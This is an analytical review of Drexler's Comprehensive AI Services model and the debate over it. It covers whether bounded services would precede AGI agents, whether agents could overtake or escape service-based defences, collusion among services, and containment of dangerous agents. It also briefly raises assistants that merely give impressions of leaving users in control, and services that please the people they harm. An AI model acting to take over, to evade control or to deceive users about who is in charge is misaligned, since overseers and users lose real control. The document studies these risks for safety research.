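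This keeps the idea of bounded tasks but loses the protection of limiting each service's knowledge. A general model organising food production would also have learned a good deal about toxins. Developers can restrict the tools and data it receives for the job, but it retains what it learned in training.

Developers have also found reasons to divide work among general models. In June 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which one model plans an investigation and assigns parts of it to several others, which work at the same time. The system scored about 90% higher than a single agent on the company's internal test, but it used around fifteen times as many tokens, the units of text that models process, as an ordinary chat. Anthropic warned that such systems were a poor fit for some work, especially where every agent needed the same context, and gave most coding as an example.

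Drexler and Ngo could each find some support in this. Dividing the work helped a great deal when the parts were separate, but much less when every member of the team needed to keep track of the whole problem. However, the members were versions of the same general-purpose model with different instructions, so they lacked most of the variety that Drexler had counted on to discourage collusion.

Some writers expect such teams to grow into something like an economy. Cosmos Institute's *Faster Horses* discusses "patchwork AGI", in which general intelligence comes from many interacting agents that negotiate prices, place orders with one another and rate each other's trustworthiness. It draws on Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that markets outperform central planners because knowledge is scattered among many people. Agents in different companies would have different local information.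 But if they all ran on a few similar models, they would share most of their general knowledge and probably many of their mistakes, so the comparison with a market of people would only partly hold.

McCluskey's warning about broad goals has not clearly come true. The agents that companies sell generally take a task from a user and stop when they finish it, even if it takes many hours. Developers have competed by making models more capable and letting them work for longer, without having to tell them to maximise a company's share price. But this evidence covers only goals that developers choose, not goals that a model acquires in training or that a customer gives it.

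## Whether services would come first and leave time to prepare

Some of Drexler's critics thought integrated agents would eventually do better than services, but still expected services to arrive first. Drexler's hopes for a safe transition also depend on having enough time to use those services to build strong defences before somebody creates the first dangerous AGI agent. Most of the people who reviewed the model accepted that services capable of building the defences would come before such an agent, but Wei Dai could not find a convincing argument in Drexler's report that the defences would be finished in time.

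### Why readers expected services first

Ngo broadly accepted that services would take over most mentally demanding jobs well before anyone built a superhuman AGI. He suggested this might happen because deep learning kept succeeding wherever there was plenty of training data, without ever learning to reason in general ways. For example, a system could learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, yet not understand the law as people do. He thought self-driving cars were a similar case. If the same happened in most professions, society would change enormously before AI became dangerous in the way alignment researchers usually discuss.

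The mechanism has held up poorly, since the models that now draft legal documents also write software and solve mathematical problems. But the claim that services would come first doesn't depend on it, because a general model can take over a lot of legal work while it is still worse than people at other things.

Shah, who had ranked CAIS above any single alternative, thought each alternative needed something qualitatively new. To emulate a human brain in software, for example, researchers would have to map it in a way nobody had managed even for *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons. An AGI agent could arrive before services if somebody discovered "the one true learning algorithm", a single method that could learn anything.

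The commenter John_Maxwell doubted that even this discovery would produce an agent. He thought generality and goal-directedness were probably independent, so developers could put the new algorithm inside each existing service without making the services more like agents. Shah mostly agreed, but predicted that somebody would build an agent anyway, because an agent could deliver economic benefits that services did not yet provide. Services therefore reduce the incentive to build agents only if they have had time to spread first.

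Shah also thought services could become superhuman without any such discovery. They could specialise far more than people do, pool the experience of many copies, and use much larger models than a human brain allows. People might still use less power and learn from fewer examples.

### What Drexler wanted the time for

Drexler set out his hopes for defence in a short section of the report, which argues that superintelligent agents with the wrong goals need not threaten world stability. It has four steps:

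1. Very powerful AI services can exist before AGI agents do.
2. People could use those services to make the world more secure.
3. If nobody opposes the preparations, the resulting defences can be very strong.
4. Strong defences can constrain dangerous agents that appear later.

Drexler argued that countries deter attacks partly with offensive weapons, so one country's protection looks like a threat to its neighbours, who arm themselves in response. He imagined impartial security services that could only defend. To design them, AI systems would compete in simulations, some inventing attacks and others inventing defences. The simulations would be physically biased in the attackers' favour, and the defenders would get far greater resources, to leave a wide margin of safety.

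People would then install the winning defences before they needed them. They would use surveillance to estimate the most that any untrustworthy actor could physically do, and security services would use enough force to prevent it. Drexler thought crude defences might require severe restrictions on everybody's physical resources, while better defences could work with milder restrictions.

He also drew on a distinction between "supercapabilities" and "superpowers". In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had described superpowers such as hacking, persuasion and strategic planning, which an agent has only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. Drexler pointed out that this depends on what everyone else can do. A superintelligent agent that appeared among superintelligent security services would have enormous abilities by today's standards but no superpowers.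 He added that some practical operating systems already had mathematical proofs of security.

The plan does not require anyone to solve the alignment problem for AGI agents. Drexler preferred it to the common hope that one benevolent agent would take control of the world. He thought people would never agree on a definition of human values for such an agent, or trust it, and that powerful countries might attack before it took control.

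The plan's first step is that services *can* come before agents. The rest of the plan needs a much stronger claim, because services could come first by only a week, and Drexler himself expected them to make agents easier to build. He also called his section on the plan an abstract sketch and left open whether the interests of powerful governments and companies would line up well enough to carry it out.

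### Dai's question about the gap

Dai asked what would stop people from assembling an AGI agent from services, or hiring services to design one, as soon as they could. If they did, superintelligent agents would appear at almost the same time as superintelligent services (A would be almost equal to S), leaving no time to prepare unopposed.

Drexler wrote that AGI agents "offer no compelling value", because services could do the same work more safely. Dai replied that many people would have a compelling motive to build an agent quickly if it could take over the world before the defences were ready. The plan might strengthen this motive, because anyone who wanted to take over would know that the opportunity was about to close.

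Shah suspected that Drexler would deny there was an opportunity to take over. If an AGI agent was not much more capable than the collection of services around it, building one quickly would not let anybody do so. Shah added that people might succeed in taking over using services alone, but he thought Drexler's argument was about accidents with AGI, not deliberate misuse.

Dai thought Drexler could not believe that agents would be no more capable than services. If that were true, ordinary policing and military defence would work against agents as they did against people who used services, and a special plan for AGI would be unnecessary. Shah attributed the inconsistency to objections Drexler had received. Many people, including Shah, had kept telling Drexler that end-to-end training would make AGI superior, so Drexler wrote a reply for readers who believed that.

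This probably explains why Drexler wrote the section, but it doesn't fix the argument. The section matters most if agents are superior to services. In that case, the defenders need a long head start, and an ambitious person has the most to gain by denying them one.

Dai and Shah returned to the problem when avturchin objected that CAIS protected only the people who used it, because nothing in it stopped others from building superintelligent agents. He thought an AI police service might help but could be less effective than police that were themselves agents. Shah answered that watching for rule-breakers was a fairly bounded task, which governments and companies were already automating. Dai asked who would deal with threats that got past the surveillance, and whether Shah was relying on unopposed preparation.

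Shah relied instead on factored cognition, the hypothesis that people or machines can solve hard problems by splitting them into small pieces, none of which requires a view of the whole. If this is right, a job that seems to need an agent, such as policing, can be split into tasks that don't. Ngo's doubts about splitting up complex work therefore apply to Shah's answer.

### Whether an agent needs another breakthrough

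Dai looked for a technical reason to expect a delay between CAIS and AGI. His best guess came from two sentences in which Drexler said that AGI, but not CAIS, required "conceptual breakthroughs". Dai did not see why AGI would need them if somebody could simply connect a strategic planner to a service that carried out its plans.

Shah's own argument was that all the methods then in use produced systems that optimised over a limited period, and nobody knew how to use them to build one that planned over a very long time. Connecting many bounded services seemed much easier. Dai replied that nobody knew how to do a lot of other things either, including some that CAIS would require, and asked why the breakthrough in long-term planning should come after all the others.

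Shah admitted that he shared Drexler's intuition without really knowing why, and suggested two possible sources for it:

- Machine learning was very good at learning tasks and very bad at explicit reasoning. Developers of services could work around this with good simulators, far more data than any person sees, or many rival designs from which they keep the best.
- People usually build complicated things from parts they understand and can predict. CAIS suits this habit, but very long-term planning may not come in convenient parts.

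Shah could imagine one way for an agent to arrive without a separate breakthrough. Developers might use powerful reinforcement learning in a very complex environment and end up with a system that plans far ahead, because the environment rewards planning. He didn't know what Drexler thought of this possibility and felt that Drexler's report paid too little attention to it.

Dai assumed that strategic planners were services, in which case the collection of services would include the missing ability. He found it plausible that strategic planning would be one of the last services to arrive, but noted that this was Shah's argument, not Drexler's. The passages Shah had pointed him to were mostly arguments that an AGI agent would not come before comprehensive services, not that it would come much later.

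Developers seem to have lengthened the tasks AI agents can handle mostly through larger models and more training, which makes a separate breakthrough look less necessary than it did. But the tasks have lengthened in stages, which fits part of Shah's view.

Dai eventually suggested that this was an important crux and that Drexler had not argued it convincingly. Shah largely agreed, though he still thought Drexler had given arguments for his position.

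### Whether agents would overtake services later

Ngo was more concerned with how the gap would end than with how long it would last. He thought people would eventually have the technology to build unified agents that maximise without limit, and that these would overtake the services. The agents would have a more efficient internal structure, and their instrumental goals would make them try harder to improve themselves. Services would improve only as far as people, who are cautious and slow, told them to.

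Shah accepted the last point but thought the effect was small. People were not slow or cautious about AI research in 2019, because they were confident that it wasn't dangerous, and they might feel the same about basic research in a world of services. Ngo also thought that a system made of tightly constrained modules was unlikely to be the best design for self-improvement, even if it was quicker to build at first. Shah saw no strong argument either way.

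Ngo expected something like "the first half of CAIS" to come true. Industry would use powerful AI everywhere, but the services would never become general enough to do the hardest thinking, such as fundamental research. Meanwhile, other researchers would work on agents and eventually succeed. Shah considered this a good model, though not clearly better than Drexler's. If Ngo was right, services would come first but never become strong enough to provide the defences.

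Shah's answer to the threat of later agents was close to Drexler's: given a long enough delay, people could use services to build global systems that controlled any new AGI, much as governments control most people. Ngo thought this required very powerful services and very good international coordination, and that each was unlikely. He added that if services arrived and caused no disaster, people would probably conclude that the warnings about AI had been wrong.

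Shah put the chance of something along these lines at "maybe something like 5%", a number he immediately called completely made up. He had no precise idea of what would count as CAIS or as good coordination. Even so, Ngo's point about public opinion is a serious difficulty for the plan, because people have the least reason to fund preparations during a peaceful period, which is the best time to prepare.

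A commenter called litvand thought any safe approach to AI would need a head start. Litvand argued that aligned AI will tend to improve more slowly than unaligned AI, because it has a more complicated goal and because human oversight takes time, so it has to stop its rivals while they are still weak. If services develop before AGI, litvand thought, it should be easier for them to get that head start.

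### Who would get there first

The head start would help only if the developers who had it were responsible. McCluskey considered it plausible that relatively responsible organisations would develop CAIS well before anybody else had equally powerful AI, but he called this assumption one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis. Drexler seemed to him to be extrapolating from existing trends in assuming that the first developer of human-level AI would resemble Google or OpenAI. McCluskey thought such an organisation would be satisfied with the progress services offered, and that moderate concern about the risks would be enough to keep it from trying anything more dangerous. A poorly funded start-up or a lone hacker might be more tempted to risk building an agent.

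If AI needed expensive hardware, McCluskey could be fairly confident that large, cautious institutions would develop it first. The last section of Drexler's report made him doubt this. Drexler compared a machine with the brain on speech, image recognition and translation, and such a machine cost about $150,000 in 2017.

| Task | Share of the machine | Guessed share of the brain | Machine's capacity compared with the brain's |
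|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ten images a second | 1/100,000 | 1/1,000 | 100 times |
| Transcribing speech as it is spoken | 1/1,000,000 | 1/1,000 | 1,000 times |
| Translating one sentence a second | 1/10,000 | 1/100 | 100 times |

As a check, Drexler used an older comparison by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had measured computer vision programs against the retina. Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain gave a ratio of about ten. Drexler concluded that affordable machines probably already matched or exceeded the brain's basic capacity, and that only the software was missing.

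The middle column is largely guesswork, as Drexler acknowledged. No brain does exactly what an image classifier does, and it is hard to say how much of human vision a classifier reproduces. Other methods give very different answers. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a brain implied that the same machine had between one brain's worth of capacity and a ten-millionth of that, depending on how much biological detail the simulation had to include.

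The table covers the computation needed to run a system that has already learned its task. Training takes much more, though Drexler thought it was still quick by human standards. He estimated that his reference machine could train the image and speech systems in hours and the translator in weeks. Those systems were narrow. Companies now spend so much on training the strongest general models that a lone hacker is very unlikely to build the first one. But running a finished model is far cheaper, so McCluskey's worry still applies to anyone who obtains a copy.

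McCluskey had some hope that human-level AI would need too many different components for a small organisation to manage, but he did not like relying on it. He also presumed that random people would not have access to services powerful enough to assemble into an AGI agent. This would require restrictions on access, which under Drexler's plan are up to whoever controls the services.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of McCluskey's review worried about how governments would use superintelligent services. If the United States discovered a much more efficient chip for neural networks and classified it, nobody else could run the services even if the software leaked, and other countries could no longer deter the United States from using the services to dominate them. The commenter thought equal access might not help either, because the services might advise every government that whoever acted first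 was certain to win.

Drexler accepted that rapid progress with privately owned tools could open wide gaps between competing groups. The leading group would then have something close to Bostrom's superpowers. It might be able to prepare unopposed, but it would not have to prepare the impartial defences Drexler had in mind.

### Dangerous services before protective ones

Dai's other objection, which had led Ngo to withdraw his support for promoting CAIS, would matter even if nobody built an AGI agent. Dai expected dangerous services to arrive before protective ones because many services that increase risk can be narrow technical problem solvers, while many that reduce it seem to require general, high-level reasoning. For example, designing new molecules requires knowledge of chemistry and a way to score the results, but judging whether society can cope with those molecules requires an understanding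 of politics, economics and human nature.

Dai concluded that CAIS was "actually quite unsafe, and hard to make safe". He thought AGI agents were highly unsafe by default, but that enough progress in safety research could perhaps make them safe. He therefore opposed pushing for CAIS until people understood the strategic situation better.

To predict the order, researchers would have to work out how each service depended on other services, new algorithms, new ideas and computing power. Dai thought this was so hard far in advance that any forecast of CAIS's safety should carry a very wide margin of error until late in the process. He saw this as the natural way to think about the safety of CAIS and was surprised that Drexler's report left it out.

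Dai's reasoning about which services are harder to build is plausible but not conclusive. Some protective work, such as finding flaws in software, is also narrow, and the surveillance and physical security that Drexler discusses might not require much philosophical judgment. Dai's argument is strongest for services that would have to advise people about their own values.

### Human safety problems

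Dai called failures of human values and judgment "human safety problems". Machine learning systems often behave badly in situations unlike those in their training, and he saw no reason to expect people to be different. AI systems that faithfully obeyed their users might give them so much power so quickly, or put them in such strange situations, that the users' moral ideas no longer applied.

While discussing this with other commenters, he gave the example of someone playing a game on a very powerful computer who discovers that the game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be conscious. Is it acceptable to switch the game off? Does it matter if the player saves the game first but never intends to restart it, or if identical creatures exist in other copies? Gut feeling is little help, because nobody's instincts developed in such situations. Always leaving the game running is not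 clearly safe either, since it might waste resources that could do more good elsewhere.

Dai developed these ideas in posts he wrote in 2018, partly in response to Drexler's draft. *A general model of safety-oriented AI development* describes a team of people, possibly with AI assistants, that builds a new AI system in each round and adds it to the team. The work stays safe if the team has certain safety properties at the start and every round preserves them, as in a mathematical proof by induction. One commenter warned that for a team of people and machines, such properties would be vague and likely to drift over many rounds. Dai agreed that it might be impossible to find properties that were both good enough and achievable.

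In another post, Dai warned against assuming that the people in such a team were safe to begin with. He also worried that several approaches to alignment would speed up the wrong kinds of thinking. Computer scientists rank some problems by difficulty, starting with those whose proposed answers a computer can check quickly. Dai thought AI might greatly speed up progress on problems near the bottom of this ranking, while philosophical problems might be near the top or outside it. People would then gain new technologies faster than the wisdom to use them.

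Drexler had told Dai that two of the problems he raised were "critically important": preventing aligned AI from accidentally corrupting human values, and defending people against AI that deliberately manipulates them. Dai was therefore disappointed that the finished report gave human safety problems only "3 short paragraphs out of hundreds of pages", and he thought those paragraphs were already in the draft before he wrote his posts. He did not say which paragraphs he meant, but they may be the consecutive ones on bad actors, disruptive products and addictive services, in which Drexler foresaw "enormous scope for high-level AI systems to please the people they harm".

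Dai also objected to Drexler's emphasis on what people might choose to do with AI. He preferred to ask how to design systems of people and AI together to minimise total risk. He feared Drexler's version would let developers tell themselves they were only building one service, that its use was somebody else's responsibility, and that comprehensive services were coming anyway. Dai said many others in AI safety also talked only about misuse.

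Shah was more hopeful. CAIS already relied on services for testing, monitoring and checking objectives against human approval. He thought it would be fairly easy to add services to assess how disruptive a technology would be, how uncertain people were about their own values, whether a plan closed off future options, and what people were likely to overlook. He asked Dai for a list of services that would help.

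Dai asked how anybody would build services that assess new technologies. History offers little training data about technologies that don't exist yet, and a narrow system could easily miss what was new about such a technology. A general-purpose reasoner might do better, but by the time one existed, AI would already have created many technologies that were risky for people. The reasoner could also replace so many separate services that the world would have moved past CAIS. And unless it was trustworthy in general, nobody would know whether to trust its answers.

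Shah admitted that he couldn't explain how to build these services. He based his optimism on the broad trend of AI doing more and more complex tasks. He compared it to iterated amplification, a training proposal by Paul Christiano in which a system answers a hard question by repeatedly dividing it into easier ones until simple systems can answer them. Shah imagined the whole field of machine learning doing something similar without central planning. At any time, the most advanced tasks would be a level or two above the existing services.

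Dai found this view sensible and used it to restate his objection. He said the services most important for safety might appear only fairly high up, or outside the structure altogether, and by then it would be hard to limit access to the services below them. Shah replied that this seemed right and that he didn't think anyone was arguing against it.

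## Whether the model should change what safety researchers do

Ngo and Shah both expected services to arrive before agents, but Ngo thought technical researchers should keep concentrating on agents, and Shah could not say what should change. The group that did study services, led by Vojta Kovařík, found that it had to define the basic concepts before it could do much research with them.

### What Drexler asked for

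According to *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Drexler wanted technical researchers mainly to study how systems of services behave as a whole. They would look for combinations of architectures, tasks and selection pressures that lead to trouble, and keep working on the older problem of specifying bounded tasks. He also wanted them to treat safety as continuing adjustment, since he expected services to fail in small ways that developers could learn from.

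Drexler's report gave a longer list of topics. He wanted models of automated AI research, studies of how to use end-to-end learning inside a structured system, and work on what might tempt developers to break safety guidelines. The guidelines could begin as a written version of the good practice developers already followed. He thought this would place little burden on organisations and would draw them into a discussion that could later turn to harder problems.

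Ngo's restatement leaves out the role Drexler saw for research on agents. Drexler expected people to want systems that plan and act in the world, and thought the rational-agent model would describe some of them well. Theorists could work out how to give such a system a bounded task, or how to match its utility function to human values when the task had no clear bounds. They could also study how evolutionary pressures might produce strategic behaviour in systems that nobody had designed as agents. He wrote that this work could "both find safe paths and mark potential hazards".

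He nevertheless thought that CAIS deserved "substantial and arguably predominant weight" in questions of safety and strategy. His dispute with agent researchers was therefore about how much weight their work should get, which is harder to settle than whether it has any use.

McCluskey drew his own practical advice from the report. He wanted a consortium of AI companies to promote safety guidelines and a shared view of how to stay on the safe side of the line between narrow and broad goals. He thought CAIS might make AI researchers less resistant to safety work, because it gave people less reason to call ordinary AI research dangerous. He also warned safety researchers to be careful about what they implied in public. Nobody knew whether a self-improving agent would progress faster than other kinds of recursive improvement, and developers who heard that such an agent was much more powerful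 might try to build one.

### Research that serves both pictures

Shah ended his LessWrong summary by writing that the model had implications for what technical safety researchers should do. In his newsletter, he said he was "still not sure how this should affect what research we do".

Shah found it hard to see how the model should change safety research, because existing methods seemed to suit services as well as agents. In preference learning, a system infers what people want from their choices or feedback. Recursive reward modelling extends this to work that people cannot easily judge, by training AI assistants to help them evaluate it. Shah pointed out that both methods would let developers specify more accurately what each service should do. Improving them would therefore be useful whether AI developed as services or as agents.

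This is a good reason not to abandon those methods, but it doesn't show that both pictures require the same research. A developer of translation services has to learn what people count as a good translation, while the developer of an agent with long-term goals may have to capture nearly everything people care about. Better specifications for individual services also would not show how thousands of them behave together, which is what Drexler wanted researchers to study.

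Shah suggested that in a world of AI services, researchers could work out the best development practices and write them down. They might recommend, for example, that developers check every plan against a model of human approval before anyone carries it out, and that they train some services to attack new ones to find faults.

His appeal to factored cognition also connects CAIS with Christiano's iterated amplification. That method splits a hard question into easier ones and uses the combined answers to train the next version of the system, so the method fails on questions that nobody can split. Similarly, the bounded services in CAIS can replace an agent only where someone can divide the agent's work among them.

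Research on splitting tasks therefore bears on Drexler's forecast as well as on Christiano's method. The newsletter issue in which Shah discussed CAIS also covered an early experiment by Christiano and his colleagues. They used amplification to train systems on simple algorithmic problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. These systems performed as well as systems trained on the correct answers and needed only slightly more training. The experiment is only slight evidence for CAIS, however, because the researchers chose problems that a short program could split up.

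Ngo had argued that he could not split the writing of his own post into smaller tasks. He thought this probably counted against amplification too, but less strongly than against CAIS. Amplification allows many layers of splitting that no person could follow, as long as people can do the small pieces at the bottom. CAIS, as he understood it, requires each service to perform a known task. If he was right, factored cognition could be true and developers could still end up with a system whose parts they could not name or inspect.

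### Ngo's case for staying with agents

Ngo argued that even if the first superintelligence was a system of services, technical researchers would do more good by studying agents with unbounded goals. He was less confident of this than of his other claims. He thought people would eventually build such agents, and that they were much more likely than services to cause an existential catastrophe.

He then pointed out that if a catastrophe has probability p and research removes a fraction c of that risk, its probability falls by p × c. A small proportional cut in a large risk can therefore do more good than a large proportional cut in a small one.

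| Initial risk | Proportional cut | Percentage points removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 5 |
| 5% | 90% | 4.5 |
| 5% | 100% | 5 |

Ngo gave the figures in the first two rows as an illustration, not as estimates for agents and services. The last row shows that removing the smaller risk completely would only match a one-tenth cut in the larger one.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on several assumptions. One is that the two risks differ by so much, which Dai's warnings about CAIS give reason to doubt. Another is that a given amount of work would cut both risks by similar proportions. Ngo allowed for an exception if research on services was significantly more tractable. Shah thought it plausibly was, and he was sure it was more neglected. By his count, one person was working on CAIS and between tens and hundreds were working on AGI agents.

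Researchers can sometimes reduce risk more by working on a smaller but more neglected problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents pose a 50% risk and services a 5% risk. Ten more researchers would cut the risk from agents by only a hundredth, because that field is crowded, but would cut the risk from services by a fifth. They would remove half a percentage point of risk by studying agents and one percentage point by studying services.

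Ngo's example also treats the two risks as separate. Drexler hoped that people would use services to contain any agents that came later. If that is possible, some work on services would also reduce the risk from agents, and Ngo's comparison would understate its value.

Shah's main complaint was that Ngo seemed to be attacking a strawman. He said Ngo had assumed that superintelligent services and agents both existed, but nobody was proposing to focus on services in a world that already had more powerful agents. Ngo replied that people were arguing for a focus on CAIS without compelling reasons to think that agents would not eventually arrive. Shah answered that "eventually is the key word here". If agents came first, he agreed that researchers should study agents. If services came first, he thought it reasonable to work on their safety and then coordinate to prevent agents or control them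 from outside. He argued that confining an agent or having a strong overseer supervise it would be much more likely to work in a world that already had powerful services.

Ngo argued that if agents were ten times as dangerous as services, and the chance that people would eventually build them was above 10%, then agents were the bigger threat. Shah accepted that this was literally true but objected to what it implied, because the factor of ten already assumes that services are fairly safe. If services carried a 15% risk of catastrophe, agents would have to carry a 150% risk, which is impossible. He also expected most research to help only if services came first or only if agents did, so he thought researchers should consider how likely each case was.

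His last objection applied well beyond CAIS. He thought people understood unlikely scenarios so poorly that most research on them would be misguided, however terrible the scenarios. He knew critics could say the same of AI safety as a whole, and said he expected most safety research to turn out useless, mainly for this reason.

Ngo's argument is strongest against anyone who treats the arrival of AI services as a reason to stop worrying about agents. It is a much weaker guide to how researchers should divide their time, because that depends on the order of events and on what an extra researcher could achieve, and neither of them had evidence on these questions.

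### Studying services and promoting them

In his revised ending, Ngo values CAIS more as a research agenda than as a prediction. He recommends investigating AI systems made of modular and bounded parts, and the ways in which they might be "safer (or more dangerous) than alternatives". In the ending he withdrew, he had assumed that such systems are safer. He now treats their safety as a research question, which people can study without sharing Drexler's forecast.

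Dai objected to promoting CAIS, but he also thought that judging its safety required working out how services depend on one another. That is research on services, so his objection is compatible with Ngo's revised ending.

The LessWrong commenter ryan_b thought CAIS was worth pursuing as a commercial template even if Shah was right that a unified agent would eventually win. He argued that money and PhDs devoted to bounded services would not go towards unbounded agents. He also thought that whoever built the first powerful agent would win everything, and that a world of services would weaken the incentive to build one by making the winnings arrive more slowly. Researchers would gain time to solve the safety problems.

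He saw two ways this could backfire. Funding for safety might fall, and somebody might find it easier to build a unified AGI by starting from the superintelligent service that coordinated the other services. Shah replied that he had never meant that people shouldn't pursue CAIS. He found the strategic question hard and had no strong opinion on it.

Another commenter hoped that companies and policymakers would aim for AI services instead of AGI, which might delay AGI. After talking to Drexler, this commenter had the impression that he was describing what he expected to happen anyway. If so, promoting his ideas would change little.

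The commercial argument depends on services and agents competing for the same money and people. The language models of the following years are evidence against this, because developers used the same general models to provide services and to build agents, and income from the services could pay for both. The argument is stronger for systems too specialised to reuse in an agent.

Nate Soares later raised a more basic doubt in an exchange with Drexler. He expected that anyone who split AI into services would either "fail to capture the heart of intelligence" or end up with enough general intelligence in one compartment to bring back the whole alignment problem. The plan seemed to him to avoid the central difficulty rather than solve it. This resembles Ngo's dilemma about powerful and weak services, but Soares drew a harsher conclusion about the research.

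### Systems of services as a research paradigm

Vojta Kovařík made the most direct attempt to turn the model into a research agenda in *AI Services as a Research Paradigm*, a post of 20 April 2020 that introduced a longer document. He had worked with five others, including Jan Kulveit and Chris van Merwijk, in an AI safety research programme. They planned to list the technical problems in CAIS, choose one and study it. They soon found that they did not know how to define the basic concepts, how to model the problems, or even what the problems were. They found many useful insights in Drexler's report, but less about how to use services in technical research.

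Kovařík's group broadened the subject to systems of services in general, including ones that fall well short of doing everything, because AI might become dangerous before it was comprehensive. They also included services that people provide, since a company or a public institution is a cluster of services too, and AI would work inside such clusters for a long time.

The longer document describes a simple abstract model in which each service takes inputs, produces outputs and learns from some measure of error. The services form a network, and some of its nodes may be people. The document also proposes a way to sort research questions, for instance by whether a system serves one person or many, and lists problems. Some are technical, such as stopping an error in one service from spreading to the others, or noticing when a system begins to behave like an agent. Others are social, such as unemployment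 and blackmail.

Kovařík suggested that researchers map the hypotheses in Drexler's report and state some of them formally, starting with the claim that nobody would have a compelling reason to replace services with an agent. He wanted a definition of agency that could distinguish agents from services, if one exists. He also thought the subject would help alignment researchers talk to outsiders, because AI at the time already took the form of services.

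The document defined a task as a change from a starting state to a desired end state. Shah commented that, by this definition, becoming supreme ruler of the world is a task, and a machine that twitches at random provides a service. Kovařík accepted the twitching machine as a service that nobody would pay for. He suspected that the definition of a service was at fault, because a system could build a house either by asking routine questions and following a standard plan, or in a very agent-like way. Shah did not mind which definition was at fault, since together they failed to capture what separates a service from an agent. Readers of the original report had the same trouble with the word "service".

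Shah also objected that most of the problems were not specific to AI. They seemed to him to be parts of a larger question, how to design a good society that can handle new technology, and he would have looked for economists and political theorists to work on them. Michael Dennis replied that for him this was the main point of CAIS. People could study how to make a good society of AI systems by asking how human societies had managed it, which took a lot of work and many failures. He thought only AI researchers could do this, because someone has to build systems that respond to laws, norms and contracts as people do.

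Kovařík suggested that Shah and Dennis were imagining different cases. In his reading, Shah was thinking about how people would cope with automation, as when an industry sheds workers, and Dennis was thinking about the parts of society that would consist mostly of AI. That seems right, and it gives AI researchers a narrower job than the document's list implies, because economists already study unemployment but few could predict how a trained system will react to a contract.

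Shah's newsletter item on the document noted that there had been little follow-up research since Drexler's report, which Kovařík had attributed to concepts that were hard to formalise. But Kulveit later helped found a research group in Prague, and its launch post, *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group*, lists a project called "Ecosystems of AI services", inspired by parts of CAIS. The project considers many AI systems that differ in power, specialisation and agency, none of them strong enough to take over the rest. It doesn't require the parts to be bounded services, which was the hardest requirement to define, but it keeps Drexler's focus on how the parts behave together.

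### Agents that act for their users

Remmelt Ellen considered the model from a business perspective in late 2020, in a post written ahead of a short talk at an online discussion day on AI safety. Ellen called the post speculative and claimed no expertise in CAIS. Ellen thought Drexler had overlooked software companies' incentive to personalise their services. The more closely a service adapts to one customer's needs, the more that customer's copy resembles an agent acting on the customer's behalf. Ellen called such systems delegated agents.

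McCluskey wondered in 2019 whether Siri and Alexa would become more like agents as they adapted to their users, and Ellen gave the commercial reason to expect this. The main example was Asana, which was turning its task-management software into an assistant that allocated work and prepared documents for a team. Ellen acknowledged that a broadband provider gains little by tailoring its product to each household, and that companies such as Google and Facebook, which earned their money from third parties, would struggle to win enough trust.

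Ellen proposed that safety researchers draw on decades of work on delegation, which they had hardly discussed. Software that negotiates for a user would make a simple test case, because it has to discover what the user wants, earn the user's trust and consider more than the current deal. Researchers could use it to study what happens when many people delegate to many systems at once.

The commercial prediction has held up fairly well. Several companies now sell assistants that remember their users and act for them, and Google, one of the counterexamples, offers an assistant that can read a subscriber's email. Ellen also saw how the incentive might go wrong, because the founders of such a company would want their assistant to explain its actions and leave the user in control, "or at least give consistent impressions thereof", and customers would find it hard to tell the difference.

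## Where research overviews and literature reviews placed the model

Several researchers surveyed the field between 2018 and 2021, and most of them treated CAIS as a forecast or as a way of thinking about advanced AI. Only a few put it among the research agendas or the designs for safe systems, although people sometimes describe it as an alternative research agenda for AI safety, and Ngo ended up valuing it mainly as an agenda. A research agenda is a set of problems to work on, with a reason to think that solving them would make AI safer. A forecast is a claim about what will probably happen, which may affect which problems look worth solving but doesn't set any.

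### An "alternate view" before the report

The model first appeared in a literature review in May 2018, before Drexler had published it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) cited a 2017 private communication with him. On his account, they wrote, AI tools could take over more and more of AI research until the whole process was superhumanly intelligent, although no part of it was an agent. They thought this might avoid some safety concerns.

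Their review has separate sections on how to understand AGI, when to expect it, what could go wrong, how to design it safely, and public policy. They put Drexler in the section on understanding AGI, under the heading "Alternate Views", next to another paper that questioned whether AGI would be a rational agent. They then gave two objections. First, Bostrom and Gwern had worried that people would find it too tempting to give a specialised tool more general abilities, especially if several organisations were competing. Second, a system of tools might acquire the properties of an agent even if every component was specialised. Both were among the main objections Drexler met in 2019, and both were in print before his report.

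The section on problems compares the research agendas of several organisations and does not mention services. For some organisations, including FHI, the reviewers inferred an agenda from recent publications. FHI's list includes reward learning, safe interruption and "distillation", which is probably Drexler's 2015 proposal for keeping AI systems specialised. If so, the reviewers included an older, more technical idea of his but not the services model, which he had not yet published.

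### Shah's headings in January 2019

Shah made most of the early classifications, and he did not settle on one. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, posted on 7 January, the day before his summary of the report, Shah (2019) argued that no theorem forces a superintelligent system to pursue goals. He expected such systems to be goal-directed by default because that is economically efficient, but he thought the dangers made it natural to look for alternatives.

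He listed three "other potential models" for future AI systems. The first two were a system that interprets ordinary-language instructions with common sense, and corrigible AI, which tries to help its overseer and keep the overseer in control. The last was CAIS, which he presented as a design people might choose to build ("Maybe we could create lots of AI services").

His example of such a design was a planner that learns to produce good plans within an hour, paired with an executor that spends an hour on the next step of a plan and leaves instructions for the steps after it. In the thread under Shah's summary, Dai used much the same combination to argue that somebody could easily assemble an AGI agent. Shah conceded in the post that a bounded service could still be goal-directed, and claimed only that it would not optimise over the long term. The example is therefore rather weak support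 for listing CAIS among alternatives to goal-directed AI.

Dai asked Shah whether he was more hopeful about the alternatives to goal-directed agents, since Shah had mostly written about what was wrong with agents. Dai was about equally pessimistic about both. He thought that researchers already had a body of theory about goal-directed agents, and that such agents would be economically efficient without further work. Anyone who built an alternative would have to make it efficient as well as safe, and competition might push the result back towards an agent. He also thought an agent could take its goal from an idealised version of human judgment, and so avoid some of the weaknesses of real people.

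Shah was more optimistic about the alternatives. He thought an adequate, informal solution would very likely be enough, and he hoped to make goal-directed agents less attractive to developers by convincing them that such agents carried a significant chance of catastrophe. But he accepted that it was unclear whether systems without goals could solve the human safety problems that worried Dai.

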